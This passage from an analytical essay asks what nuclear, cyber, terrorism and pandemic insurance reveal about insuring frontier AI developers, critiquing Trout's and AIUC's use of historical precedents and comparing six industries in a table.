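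The result fell substantially between the 1970s and the 1980s. Taylor warned that the trend was more trustworthy than the absolute values, which had large uncertainties. According to a letter from the NRC (1983), INPO had already complained that an earlier report in the same series overstated the frequency of severe core damage thirtyfold. But INPO reached that conclusion partly by counting fixes made after the accidents. The values are too uncertain to show whether insurers or engineers were closer to the truth.

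American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another accident that damaged a core. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, there should have been about ten. Reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, so the 1981 premiums could have been right when insurers set them. But the average liability premium barely fell as a share of the coverage limit, from 0.24% in 1981 ($380,000 for $160 million of cover) to 0.22% in 2025 ($1.1 million for $500 million at a site with one reactor). If the premium were a good measure of the insurers' expectations, that share should have fallen much further.

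One explanation is that the premium contains a large margin for uncertainty. Chernick and colleagues allowed for only a small one, arguing that even a total loss of $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad, would have cost American insurers only about 4% of a year's profits. But Trout's 2024 paper itself cites research showing that insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk. If ANI charged three times its expected losses, the same premiums would imply a risk of about 1 in 1,200. ANI also had little pressure to lower its margin on liability cover, since operators had to buy that cover and no other pool sold it.

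A margin alone could hardly explain a 50-fold gap. The premiums suggest that insurers had less confidence than the Rasmussen report expressed, and their caution was sensible. But the premiums are poor evidence that insurers knew the actual frequency of accidents.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the liability cap, so operators don't pay for all the risk they create. A 2002 article in Regulation, a Cato Institute magazine, counts the cap among nuclear subsidies worth tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

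Estimates of this subsidy differ widely. In 1990 the economists Dubin and Rothwell valued it at about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, proposed further corrections.

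*Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) examines a Canadian reactor whose operator was liable for at most 75 million Canadian dollars and paid $125,000 a year to insure that amount. The premium provides some evidence about accidents that cost less than the cap, but the subsidy depends on accidents that cost more. Much of the uncertainty comes from having to assume how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose an American accident caused $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion above the current cap. The subsidy would be worth $84,000 per reactor-year if the annual chance of that accident were one in a million, and $8.4 million if it were one in 10,000.

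Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy would limit what an operator paid anyway. No power company could pay $100 billion, and the shared layer raises more than most could pay alone. That is a good argument for the shared layer, though it doesn't show that the cap should be $16 billion rather than $50 billion. The NRC told Congress in a report that the system has operated for more than 60 years at minimal cost. But a guarantee against a rare disaster can be valuable even if nobody has yet had to pay on it. Japan's payments to victims of the 2011 Fukushima accident already total several times the American cap.

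Private insurers provide a small share of the cover, and the amount has not kept up with inflation. The American Nuclear Society notes that the NRC raised the required private cover from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. The $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million today. Trout acknowledges that cover has not grown much in real terms, but points out that insurers now keep more of the risk themselves and pass less to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. Even so, after almost 70 years and only one large liability loss, they carry about 3% of the total cover and leave most of the cost of a catastrophe to others.

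### Who made reactors safer?

Taylor's report credits NRC rules for much of the improvement in safety after Three Mile Island. One set of rules covered auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply that helps cool a reactor when the main one fails. Plants added automatic starting and independent power, which made the system 5 to 100 times more reliable. The NRC also required clearer control rooms and emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew what had gone wrong. Operators had to take part of their licensing tests on simulators.

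The NRC staff were assessing their own agency's work, so they may have been generous to it. They also praised INPO's plant evaluations, training programme and warnings about significant events, and said they could not measure how much of the improvement came from the NRC, INPO or individual companies. Insurers may deserve some of the credit for INPO's contribution, because NEIL made INPO membership a condition of cover. Nobody has measured the insurers' part, and there is no comparison group of similar American plants without insurance or INPO inspections.

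If insurance had a net regulatory effect here, it probably came through INPO. But INPO's leverage also depended on the NRC, which could shut a plant down.

### Fixed sites and familiar physics

An American nuclear insurer knows where every reactor is and who runs it, because operating one requires a licence. It can count the people living nearby and estimate what a radioactive release might cost. Its engineers can inspect the same plant for decades. A frontier AI developer needs no comparable licence, and a model can run in many places at once.

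Reactor designs, unlike AI models, have also stayed much the same, so an accident at one plant can reveal a fault at many others. Regulators become more cautious when designs change. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act for only 10 years rather than the typical 20, mainly because companies were starting to build new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress still extended the act to 2065.

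Engineers also understand how a reactor fails. A core overheats if it loses cooling, so they can list the equipment that would have to break and estimate how often each part fails. If a reactor loses its main water supply once in ten years, and the backup fails one time in a thousand, it will lose both about once in 10,000 years. Estimates like this can be badly wrong when operators make mistakes or one fault disables both systems, but they let an insurer learn from near misses. After the Rancho Seco plant in California lost auxiliary feedwater in 1978, NRC staff estimated how close it had come to core damage, and that one event made up 86% of the year's total risk. An AI developer can record its near misses too, but nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate how close any of them came to a catastrophe.

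## Where did insurers misprice a new risk or fail to reduce harm?

Cyber insurance is the existing type of insurance most similar to AI insurance. It pays when somebody breaks into a company's computers, and often when a software failure stops the company from working. The risk changes every year, and thousands of customers depend on the same few suppliers. Cyber insurance has mostly been profitable, but there is little evidence that it has prevented break-ins. Insurers did worse with terrorism and the Covid-19 pandemic, because many had agreed to cover losses without charging for them.

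### What the American government hoped for

The case against cyber insurance as a safety measure comes mainly from Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) trace the market to a 2002 California law that made companies tell Californians when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft began to sue, and early policies mainly helped with the lawsuits. In a 2015 survey they cite, the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people.

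In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked and then offer discounts for them, like the sprinkler discount in section 1. Insurers could also revise their terms at every annual renewal, while a new regulation might take years. The market did grow, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never settled on a set of proven precautions that they would reward customers for adopting.

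### Premiums that ignore security

Insurers usually assess a company's computer security with a long questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether the company encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully answer yes to both and still have encrypted the data badly, or have forgotten a few old accounts that need only a password. A technical test could catch these mistakes, but it requires expensive specialists. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that customers and brokers press insurers to keep the assessment light. An insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't.

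Most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. Two hospitals with the same revenue therefore pay about the same, even if one spends twice as much on security. That hospital has fewer break-ins, but its insurer keeps much of the money this saves.

Trout replies that even a crude premium does some good, because it rises with the scale of a company's operations and so discourages excessive activity. That works if the insurer measures scale by something that tracks the dangerous activity, as mileage does for cars. Revenue tracks cyber risk only loosely. For example, a retailer that raises its prices may pay more for insurance even if it stores no more customer records than before.

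Insurers also have trouble knowing which precautions deserve a discount. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains that scarce data on past incidents makes it hard to test insurers' pricing models. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to anticipate a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

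Cyber insurers have dealt with the worst cases mostly by not covering them. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every country and industry at once. Many insurers exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and they limit how much cyber cover they sell. They have also asked the government for a backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. These exclusions keep insurers solvent but, like the AI exclusions in section 2, give them no reason to help prevent the attacks they exclude.

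### Investigations that leave no report

Insurers often fail to learn from computer break-ins the way the factory mutuals learned from mill fires, and two papers based on interviews explain why. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people in the same professions. The papers share three authors and probably many of the interviews, so they are better treated as one body of evidence.

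A customer who discovers a break-in calls the insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically answers. The lawyer recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list, who often charge about 30% less than usual. In many cases the lawyer hires them on the customer's behalf. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's internal documents, but generally not its confidential legal advice. If the investigators work for the lawyer, the company can argue that their findings are part of that advice.

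To protect that argument, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and increasingly not to write a final report. When there is a report, some lawyers suggest changes that obscure what caused the break-in. One investigator said he had learned never to comment on a client's security, especially in writing, even if the password was "password" with a zero in it.

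According to Schwarcz and colleagues, insurers "virtually never" receive written findings from these investigations. Instead, the lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone. One broker described lawyers who showed slides to insurers but refused to let them keep copies or take photographs.

Insurers accept this partly because they also pay for any lawsuit that follows. A report that would help them price the next policy might prove the current customer negligent, and the insurer would then owe the damages. Insurers also fear losing business if they demand more. As a result, even an insurer with thousands of claims may not know which safeguards the victims had. Aviation insurers have less of this problem because a public investigator publishes the cause of a crash.

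The interviews document how lawyers behave, but we can't tell from them how many later break-ins a written report would have prevented. Some participants defended the system, saying that lawyers and investigators who already work together, at prices agreed in advance, respond faster in a crisis. Woods and colleagues note that researchers generally rate insurers' help after a break-in more highly than their efforts to prevent one. Trout accepts that lawyers sometimes block the sharing of findings, and proposes making companies disclose incidents so that they have less to hide. The federal government did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, and the reporting duty had still not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025.

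### Did insurers price in NotPetya?

Trout replies that insurers had successfully allowed for attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya in their prices. These two pieces of malicious software spread around the world in 2017, and he puts the insured losses at $60 million and $3 billion, respectively. Yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years. Among the insurers that sold the largest and most complex policies between 2015 and 2017, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they earned in premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

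But cyber policies did not cover most of the NotPetya losses. *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) reports that Property Claim Services, which estimates the insurance industry's losses, attributed roughly 90% of the $3 billion to silent cover, meaning policies that did not name cyber risk. The drug company Merck alone accounted for about $2 billion. Artemis reported that when the industry estimate stood at $2.7 billion, policies that named cyber risk had paid just over $300 million of it.

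Property insurers bore most of the rest. Their policies covered income lost when a business couldn't operate, but were unclear about whether a computer attack counted. Merck's insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, which their policies excluded. They lost in court, and the last of them settled in January 2024. The 32.4% therefore leaves out most of the loss that cyber insurers are said to have handled well. Cyber insurers withstood a loss of about $300 million, while property insurers had to pay several times as much for a risk they had mostly not priced. Property insurers could afford it because their business is so large that single storms regularly cost them more than $1 billion.

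Cyber insurers' loss ratio in 2017 was 32.4%, meaning they collected about three dollars in premiums for every dollar they paid out. This is also odd evidence of accurate pricing, since Trout himself says that ratios below 40% suggest an insurer is charging too much.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which moved employees to working from home on poorly protected computers. Remote work probably added to the losses, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before any lockdown. At least part of the pricing error therefore came from misjudging ransomware itself, which cyber insurers knew they were covering.

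The ratios recovered to an average of 40% to 50% between 2022 and 2024, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. The US ratio rose to 53% in 2025, according to data from AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Prices had by then fallen for eight quarters in a row. A ratio of 53% is still within the 40% to 60% that Trout considers normal, though it may get worse. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) describes a shift towards claims by outsiders, which take longer to settle.

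A decade of ordinary results also cannot show that insurers have priced a catastrophe correctly. Trout lists a 2023 estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that the kind of disaster expected once in 250 years would cost American insurers $30 billion. That is about twice the cyber premiums that insurers collected worldwide in 2024, which NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) puts at nearly $15 billion. Insurers would get through ten years without such a disaster about 96% of the time if the yearly chance is 1 in 250, and about 82% of the time if it is 1 in 50, so ten years without one hardly helps to show which chance is right.

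### A steady loss ratio and more break-ins

Suppose Trout is right that cyber insurers charge enough in total. Their customers may still be no safer. Take an insurer with 1,000 customers, each of which has a 2% chance of a break-in costing $500,000 in any year. It expects 20 break-ins and $10 million of claims:

1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million

A hypothetical insurer charges 1,000 customers $20,000 each, collects $20 million and has an expected loss ratio of 50%. Attackers then get better tools, and each customer's annual chance of a break-in doubles from 2% to 4%. The insurer doubles its premiums. It now expects $20 million of claims on $40 million of premiums, so its expected loss ratio is still 50%, but it expects 40 break-ins a year instead of 20.

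The ratio can also stay at 50% when careful and careless customers pay the same premium, so it can't show whether customers save money by becoming more careful. Trout acknowledges that the total is weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

In the United States, the number of cyber claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000, while the number of policies hardly changed, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. The average loss ratio for those years stayed healthy anyway, which shows that insurers can do well while their customers suffer more harm. Some of the increase may come from better counting, because regulators had just overhauled how insurers report their cyber business. The rise in claims also doesn't mean that insurance caused more break-ins.

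### Do the required precautions work?

Trout's better evidence is that cyber insurers have changed what they demand. They now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using an annual questionnaire. If a scan finds a server with a known flaw, the insurer can warn the customer before an attacker exploits it. Partnerships with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information an insurer needs, make continuous scanning cheaper.

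This partly answers the complaint about questionnaires. A scan with enough access to the customer's systems could find mistakes such as an old account without multi-factor authentication. An insurer can also demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces losses, so it doesn't need the pricing data that Schwarcz and Wolff say it lacks. A company that has to adopt multi-factor authentication to get cover has improved its security in a way that a flat premium would not have required.

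Nobody seems to have directly tested, even in research published in 2025 and 2026, whether cyber insurance leaves companies with fewer break-ins than they would have had without it. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), an analysis of Canadian businesses, warns of moral hazard because an insurer can't directly see how well protected a company is. Woods and colleagues cite earlier studies arguing that cyber insurance has done little for prevention, but much of that work predates continuous scanning.

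Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading. Large companies with valuable data attract more attacks and also buy more insurance, while companies with poor security may fail to qualify for it. An insured company also has a reason to report a break-in that an uninsured one might not disclose. A better study would compare similar companies whose policies renewed just before and just after their insurer began requiring multi-factor authentication. Insurers have the records to do this, and a good result would help them sell policies.

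Insurers' shared requirements can also make losses more correlated. If every insurer requires the same type of product and a few firms dominate its sale, one mistake can affect a large share of customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a leading supplier of endpoint detection, crashed millions of Windows computers. Early estimates put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. There is no evidence that insurers' demands caused the outage, and endpoint detection probably makes most companies safer on an ordinary day.

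### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers hadn't reacted much. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers owed $32.5 billion. It was the most expensive event they had ever faced.

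After the September 11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover, and afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million. The price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, though the danger to the airport is very unlikely to have grown that much. Insurers had lost capital and no longer trusted their estimates, so the new price included a very large margin for uncertainty.

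Within a week of the September 11 attacks, airlines' insurers gave notice that they would cut war-risk cover for injuries and damage on the ground to $50 million per airline. Banks and leasing companies wouldn't let their aircraft fly with so little cover, so governments in the United States and Europe promised to cover the gap. The American government had closed the airspace for security reasons, and airlines were flying again before the insurers' notice expired, so Trout overstates the effect in writing that commercial aviation "ground to a halt" for lack of insurance.

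CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". Airlines were nearly in this position in 2001, but governments supplied the cover to keep aircraft flying. Companies whose work a government considers essential may expect the same help, which would weaken insurers' threat to withdraw.

### How the federal backstop works

Some construction projects also stalled because they couldn't get the terrorism cover that lenders required. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can generally decline it, and commits the government to share the losses from a large attack. Congress has changed the amounts several times. Under the version it passed in 2019, which runs to the end of 2027, the scheme works like this:

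1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism. The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million.
2. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year on the types of policy that the Act covers.
3. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
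4. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more.
5. The government recovers some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion on these policies last year and now faces $700 million in claims from an attack. It pays the first $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million and the insurer pays $100 million, so the insurer pays $300 million in total.

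The Act made cover available again at prices most businesses could pay, but it does less to encourage precautions. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its 80% share, so that share has no price that could vary with risk. The later surcharge applies to small-town offices as well as famous skyscrapers. Insurers can still vary their own prices, and Trout cites evidence that premiums differ at least by industry. He adds that underwriters distrust their terrorism models but find them better than nothing.

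Even accurate prices might not reduce terrorism much. An owner who puts barriers in front of a building may save lives there, but an attacker can choose the building next door instead. Installing sprinklers in one house, by contrast, doesn't make a fire next door more likely. Cyber insurers also face attackers who can switch targets, and AI insurers will too where harm comes from deliberate misuse of a model.

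### The pandemic

Covid-19 affected several kinds of insurance at once. Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic. They and their reinsurers used records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra deaths one might cause, and European rules require them to hold capital against that possibility. According to Trout, they came through fairly well.

Life insurers fared better because Covid mostly killed older people, who often have little life insurance left. Some older people also receive annuities, which insurers stop paying when the recipient dies. A disease that killed mainly working parents would have been a harder test of the insurers' models. Their preparation secured only their ability to pay claims. It wasn't meant to prevent infections, and there is no sign that it did.

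Business-interruption insurers did worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their policies replace income that a business loses when it can't operate, usually because a fire or storm has damaged its premises. When governments closed restaurants and shops for months, the owners filed claims. Trout says insurers had failed to foresee long lockdowns, and that many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

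How much they owed depended heavily on the policy's wording and the country. In January 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders, many of whom were covered for closures caused by a disease in the area. Most American courts sided with insurers, because a virus doesn't physically damage a building. American insurers could also rely on a clearer exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria, which the Insurance Services Office had introduced in 2006 after the SARS outbreak. The same organisation wrote the generative AI exclusions in section 2.

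### Could insurers have told the difference in advance?

Trout argues from these cases that insurers price a risk competently when they know it exists, even if they are very unsure how likely or costly it is, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. He counts large cyberattacks, reactor accidents (whose pricing section 5 covered) and pandemic deaths as known risks. His examples of unimagined risks are attacks on the scale of September 2001 and the indirect effects of Covid, which he says governments, businesses and markets also missed.

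The distinction between losses insurers had imagined and losses they hadn't has some merit. Life insurers had modelled a pandemic and stayed solvent, while other insurers had charged nothing for the same risk. But the distinction is useful only if someone can apply it before a loss happens. Afterward, one can always say that an insurer that lost a lot of money hadn't imagined that exact loss.

Somebody in the industry had thought of most of the "unimagined" losses beforehand. British insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies after an IRA bomb in London in 1992, and Britain had a government-backed terrorism reinsurer by 1993, eight years before the attacks on New York. The American virus exclusion came 14 years before Covid. Before NotPetya, some insurers sold policies against cyberattacks while others covered the same attacks without charging for them. A specialist quoted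 in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya* (2020) said that an insurer offering partial cyber cover inside some other policy was "playing with fire". Insurers had heard of these dangers, but those who ended up paying hadn't connected them with the policies they sold.

This suggests a test that an outsider can apply in advance: read the policy to see whether it names the danger and whether the insurer charged for it. American terrorism cover before 2001 fails this test, as do the property policies that paid Merck. Life insurance passes for pandemic deaths, because insurers had explicitly allowed for them. The cyber policies that paid the small remainder of the NotPetya loss also pass.

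The test is less useful for finding mistakes about the size of a risk. Many British business-interruption policies named infectious disease, but insurers seem to have had a local outbreak in mind, not a national lockdown. Cyber policies named ransomware, and insurers still had to double or triple many premiums. American insurers knew that terrorists bombed buildings, but the losses they had seen were a few hundred million dollars, and the September 11 attacks cost them roughly a hundred times more. Trout calls that risk unimagined, but it could also count as a recognised risk with the wrong price, because an insurer in 2000 could reasonably have said that it knew about terrorism.

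The successes Trout cites also involve risks that insurers agreed to keep after limiting their possible losses. He notes that cyber insurers' profits depend partly on exclusions and on low limits for catastrophes. When insurers recognise a danger they consider too large, they often exclude it, as they did with viruses in 2006 and terrorism after 2001. Trout recommends that insurers work through imagined disasters, in exercises similar to those under the American terrorism scheme. These could well uncover unpriced risks. But he concedes that an insurer newly alerted to the risk of an AI catastrophe would probably just exclude it.

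AI risk in 2026 is hard to place in either of Trout's groups. Insurers discuss it constantly, and some have already excluded it. Yet if Aon's rough figure in section 2 is right, more than 90% of the AI risk they carry is covered by policies that never mention AI. Property insurers were in much the same position with cyberattacks just before NotPetya.

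## Why draw on many industries rather than one?

Property insurers just before NotPetya are a good comparison for the AI risk hidden in old policies. They are a poor one for a frontier developer, which has few competitors and might one day cause a loss larger than any cyberattack so far. Nuclear insurers are used to few customers and enormous losses, but not to a technology that changes within months. People who argue from precedent therefore often combine several industries. The argument for doing so has three steps:

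1. No insured industry has all the features of frontier AI that matter to an insurer, but each has some of them.
2. What insurers achieve depends on particular features, such as how often losses happen and whether an inspector can see the danger.
3. So a lesson applies to frontier AI to the extent that frontier AI has the features that produced it, whatever else the two industries have in common.

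Car insurers pay for crash ratings, which work because a carmaker keeps selling the same model for years after the test. The lesson that insurers should fund a testing laboratory depends on this long sales period, so it applies to AI only if the tests can keep up with new models.

The first step is easy to support. The second is a causal claim, and these industries' histories contain few clean tests of it. The third follows only if a feature has much the same effect when the other features change, and that assumption may be false.

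### How AIUC's founders answer the objection

In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that no industry got everything right, "nor is there a perfect analogy for AI". He says AIUC tries to bring together lessons from many industries. The host, Nathan Labenz, told listeners that he had invested in the company.

Dattani and his co-founder Rune Kvist use different industries for different lessons. They cite fire and car insurance as examples of insurers paying for standards and inspections. Based on cyber insurance, they predict that AI cover will split off into separate policies after years of lawsuits over the old ones. Nuclear power is their model for capping what private insurers must pay. They also plan AIUC's finances with the failure of the credit rating agencies in mind, which lowered their standards before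 the 2008 financial crisis.

This is a reasonable method, but each borrowed lesson still has to be accurate. Kvist says on the podcast that the American government pays for nuclear damage above $15 billion, but Congress has promised only to consider further help once the operators' money runs out (section 5). People can still argue for a government backstop for AI, but current American nuclear law is not a precedent for a guaranteed one.

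Trout writes in his 2025 paper that both sides of the debate, himself included, had so far been content to list more and more examples of insurers succeeding or failing. He tries to do better by sorting the examples according to the type of customer, risk, insurer and market.

### Six industries compared

The last column of the table describes frontier AI developers. Deployers are far more numerous and have smaller losses. The figures for the largest losses are only roughly comparable, because Trout's figure of about $10 billion for NotPetya is the worldwide cost of a real event, most of it uninsured, while the AI figure is AIUC's estimate for an event that hasn't happened.

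| Feature | Buildings | Cars | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of insureds | Millions | Millions | 765 airlines with western-built jets in 2003 | 95 American reactors | Many thousands of businesses | A few developers |
| Frequency of loss | Rare for one building, steady across a large pool | About one liability claim per driver in ten years | Rare for any one airline | One large American liability loss in almost 70 years | Nearly 50,000 American claims in 2024 | Some security incidents, no catastrophe yet |
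| Correlation | High within a city | Low | One design fault can ground a fleet | Shared designs and a shared reputation | High, through shared software | High, through shared models |
| Largest loss | A city fire that bankrupts local insurers | One serious crash | Reportedly about $3 billion (737 MAX) | Several times the $16.3 billion American cap (Fukushima) | About $10 billion (NotPetya) | Unknown; one estimate is $100 billion |
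| Speed of technical change | Decades | Years | Years | Decades | Months | Months |
| Hostile actors | Occasional arsonists | Thieves and fraudsters | Rare but very costly | Rare | The main cause of loss | People who misuse models |
| Clarity of liability | Matters little, since owners insure their own property | Fairly clear, with many past cases | High on international flights | High, since claims go to the operator's cover | Disputed | Unsettled |
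| Ease of inspection | Easy | Easy with a device in the car | Good, but relies on certification | Good, at fixed sites | Partial, through scans | Partial, through tests |
| Regulator | Enforces building codes | Sets vehicle standards | Certifies aircraft | Licenses plants and can close them | Limited and divided | Some disclosure laws, no licence |

Aviation and nuclear power are the best guides to insuring a small number of customers, though frontier AI has even fewer. In section 5's example of a $2 billion nuclear accident, the operators shared $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor. If five AI developers split the $1.5 billion equally, each would owe $300 million. They would have much more reason to watch each other than nuclear operators do, but the loss would be spread much less widely.

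In the frequency and size of losses, nuclear power is the closest match to what people fear from AI developers, while cars are closer to the everyday mistakes of deployers. Kvist suggests on the podcast that insurers could start with AI risks that cost millions and work up to tens of billions as they gain confidence. This assumes that insurers can learn about large losses from small ones. They can with cars, because fatal and minor crashes have many of the same causes. But a thousand records of chatbots giving customers wrong information might be of very little use for estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

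The best precedents for correlated losses are cyber insurance and the old city fires. Insurers learned from the fires to limit how much they covered in one place. The 737 MAX is also useful because the fault came from a supplier that many airlines shared, as it would if many companies used the same faulty AI model.

Cyber is the only industry in the table where the danger changes as fast as it does in AI. Cyber and terrorism are also the best guides to hostile actors. Trout notes in his 2025 paper that kidnap insurance could make the policyholder a more attractive target, because kidnappers can expect a larger ransom, although insurers in that market have worked hard to prevent this. In his 2026 essay, he expects AI to have less of an adversary problem than cyber, "at least where AI systems aren’t scheming against their creators". But the first catastrophe he lists there is bioterrorism,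 which requires a hostile person.

The precedents for clear liability are the aviation treaties, nuclear law and workers' compensation. Workers' compensation, which most states adopted in the 1910s, made American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. According to Trout, insurers' engineers then worked to reduce injuries, and better technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. It is hard to know how much credit the insurers deserve, because the fall he cites starts more than a decade after many of the laws and factories had other reasons to replace old machinery.

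Inspections of buildings and nuclear plants are poor guides to inspecting AI, because in those industries an engineer can look at the thing that might fail. Cyber insurers' continuous scans are a closer match, since they examine software while it is in use. Cyber is also the closest match on regulation, because a government agency set binding safety rules in each of the other four industries. Even the best results from those four are therefore evidence about insurers working alongside a regulator.

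Frontier AI looks like nuclear power in having few firms, rare losses and a possible catastrophe. It looks like cyber in its speed, attackers, unsettled liability and light regulation. None of the five older industries combines both sets of features.

### Features that work together

Drawing lessons from one feature at a time is risky if the features depend on each other, and nuclear power is the clearest case. Its mutual insurer, NEIL, requires members to join the inspection body INPO, and Trout reports that INPO's inspections now affect NEIL's premiums. A federal regulator that can take away a licence backs both. Trout cites research arguing that self-regulation lasts only while companies fear that the government will impose stricter rules if it fails.

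The order of events also suggests that no single part was enough. Operators were responsible for each other's losses from 1975, but Trout points out that they formed neither a mutual nor an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island in 1979. He blames the payment arrangement, under which they would owe money only after an accident, whereas a mutual collects premiums in advance. That may be part of the reason, but the accident was also a large shock, and the regulator tightened its rules afterwards.

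Three Mile Island happened even though American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant. Trout concedes this point to sceptics but takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders. The before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because after 1979 the industry gained INPO and stricter federal rules as well as a mutual.

Shared reputation can also work against safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out in court. Trout recounts that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Concern for the industry's image led operators to inspect each other's plants, but it also led them to shut down a public source of information. A mutual of AI developers would likewise have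 reasons both to inspect its members and to keep damaging information private. Without a regulator that can demand the facts, the motive for secrecy might be the stronger one.

The table has five precedents, too few to measure how much each of its nine features matters. If each feature had only two possible values, there would be 512 combinations. Even if the features never interacted, estimating nine separate effects and a baseline would take at least ten cases. A comparison across industries can still suggest which features matter.

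Changes within one industry give better evidence because most other features stay the same. When a car insurer monitored some drivers and not others, the law, the roads and the cars were much the same for both groups. The evidence for monitoring is therefore stronger than the evidence for mutual ownership, even though it comes from an industry that looks less like frontier AI.

### How to choose cases without choosing the answer

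Trout and colleagues rely on houses, electrical goods and cars, all of which they count as successes. They leave out cyber insurance, which resembles AI insurance more closely than any of those three do. Kvist claims more broadly, in Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, that the blueprint of insurance, standards and audits "shows up again and again throughout history". That is true, but it doesn't show how often the blueprint worked. A writer could find three success stories even if insurers had reduced harm in only five of twenty industries.

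Failures may also be harder to find. For example, the Philadelphia Contributionship is still in business and has an archive, but Charleston's older fire insurer lasted about five years.

Trout treats the other side much more fairly in his 2025 paper than in the article he wrote with AIUC's founders. The paper cites research finding that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits. The article alone gives a more hopeful picture than Trout's own research supports.

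Even when a comparison includes failures, people can use the same industry to support opposite arguments. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a warning because accidents turned the public against it for a generation. Trout's 2026 essay repeats the warning, then calls today's American reactors a remarkable achievement "in no small part thanks to insurers". Both statements could be true, because the public may reject an industry that has become safe. But someone who can count nuclear power as either a success or a failure can more easily reach the conclusion they prefer.

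The choice of precedents can also predetermine the conclusion. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) draws on nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice. It recommends compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the worst events. In four of its five precedents, the government has carried or promised to carry part of the loss, so a plan based on them was likely to include federal reinsurance. These cases can show how to keep cover available, but they are weaker evidence that cover reduces harm, as the terrorism scheme in section 6 illustrates.

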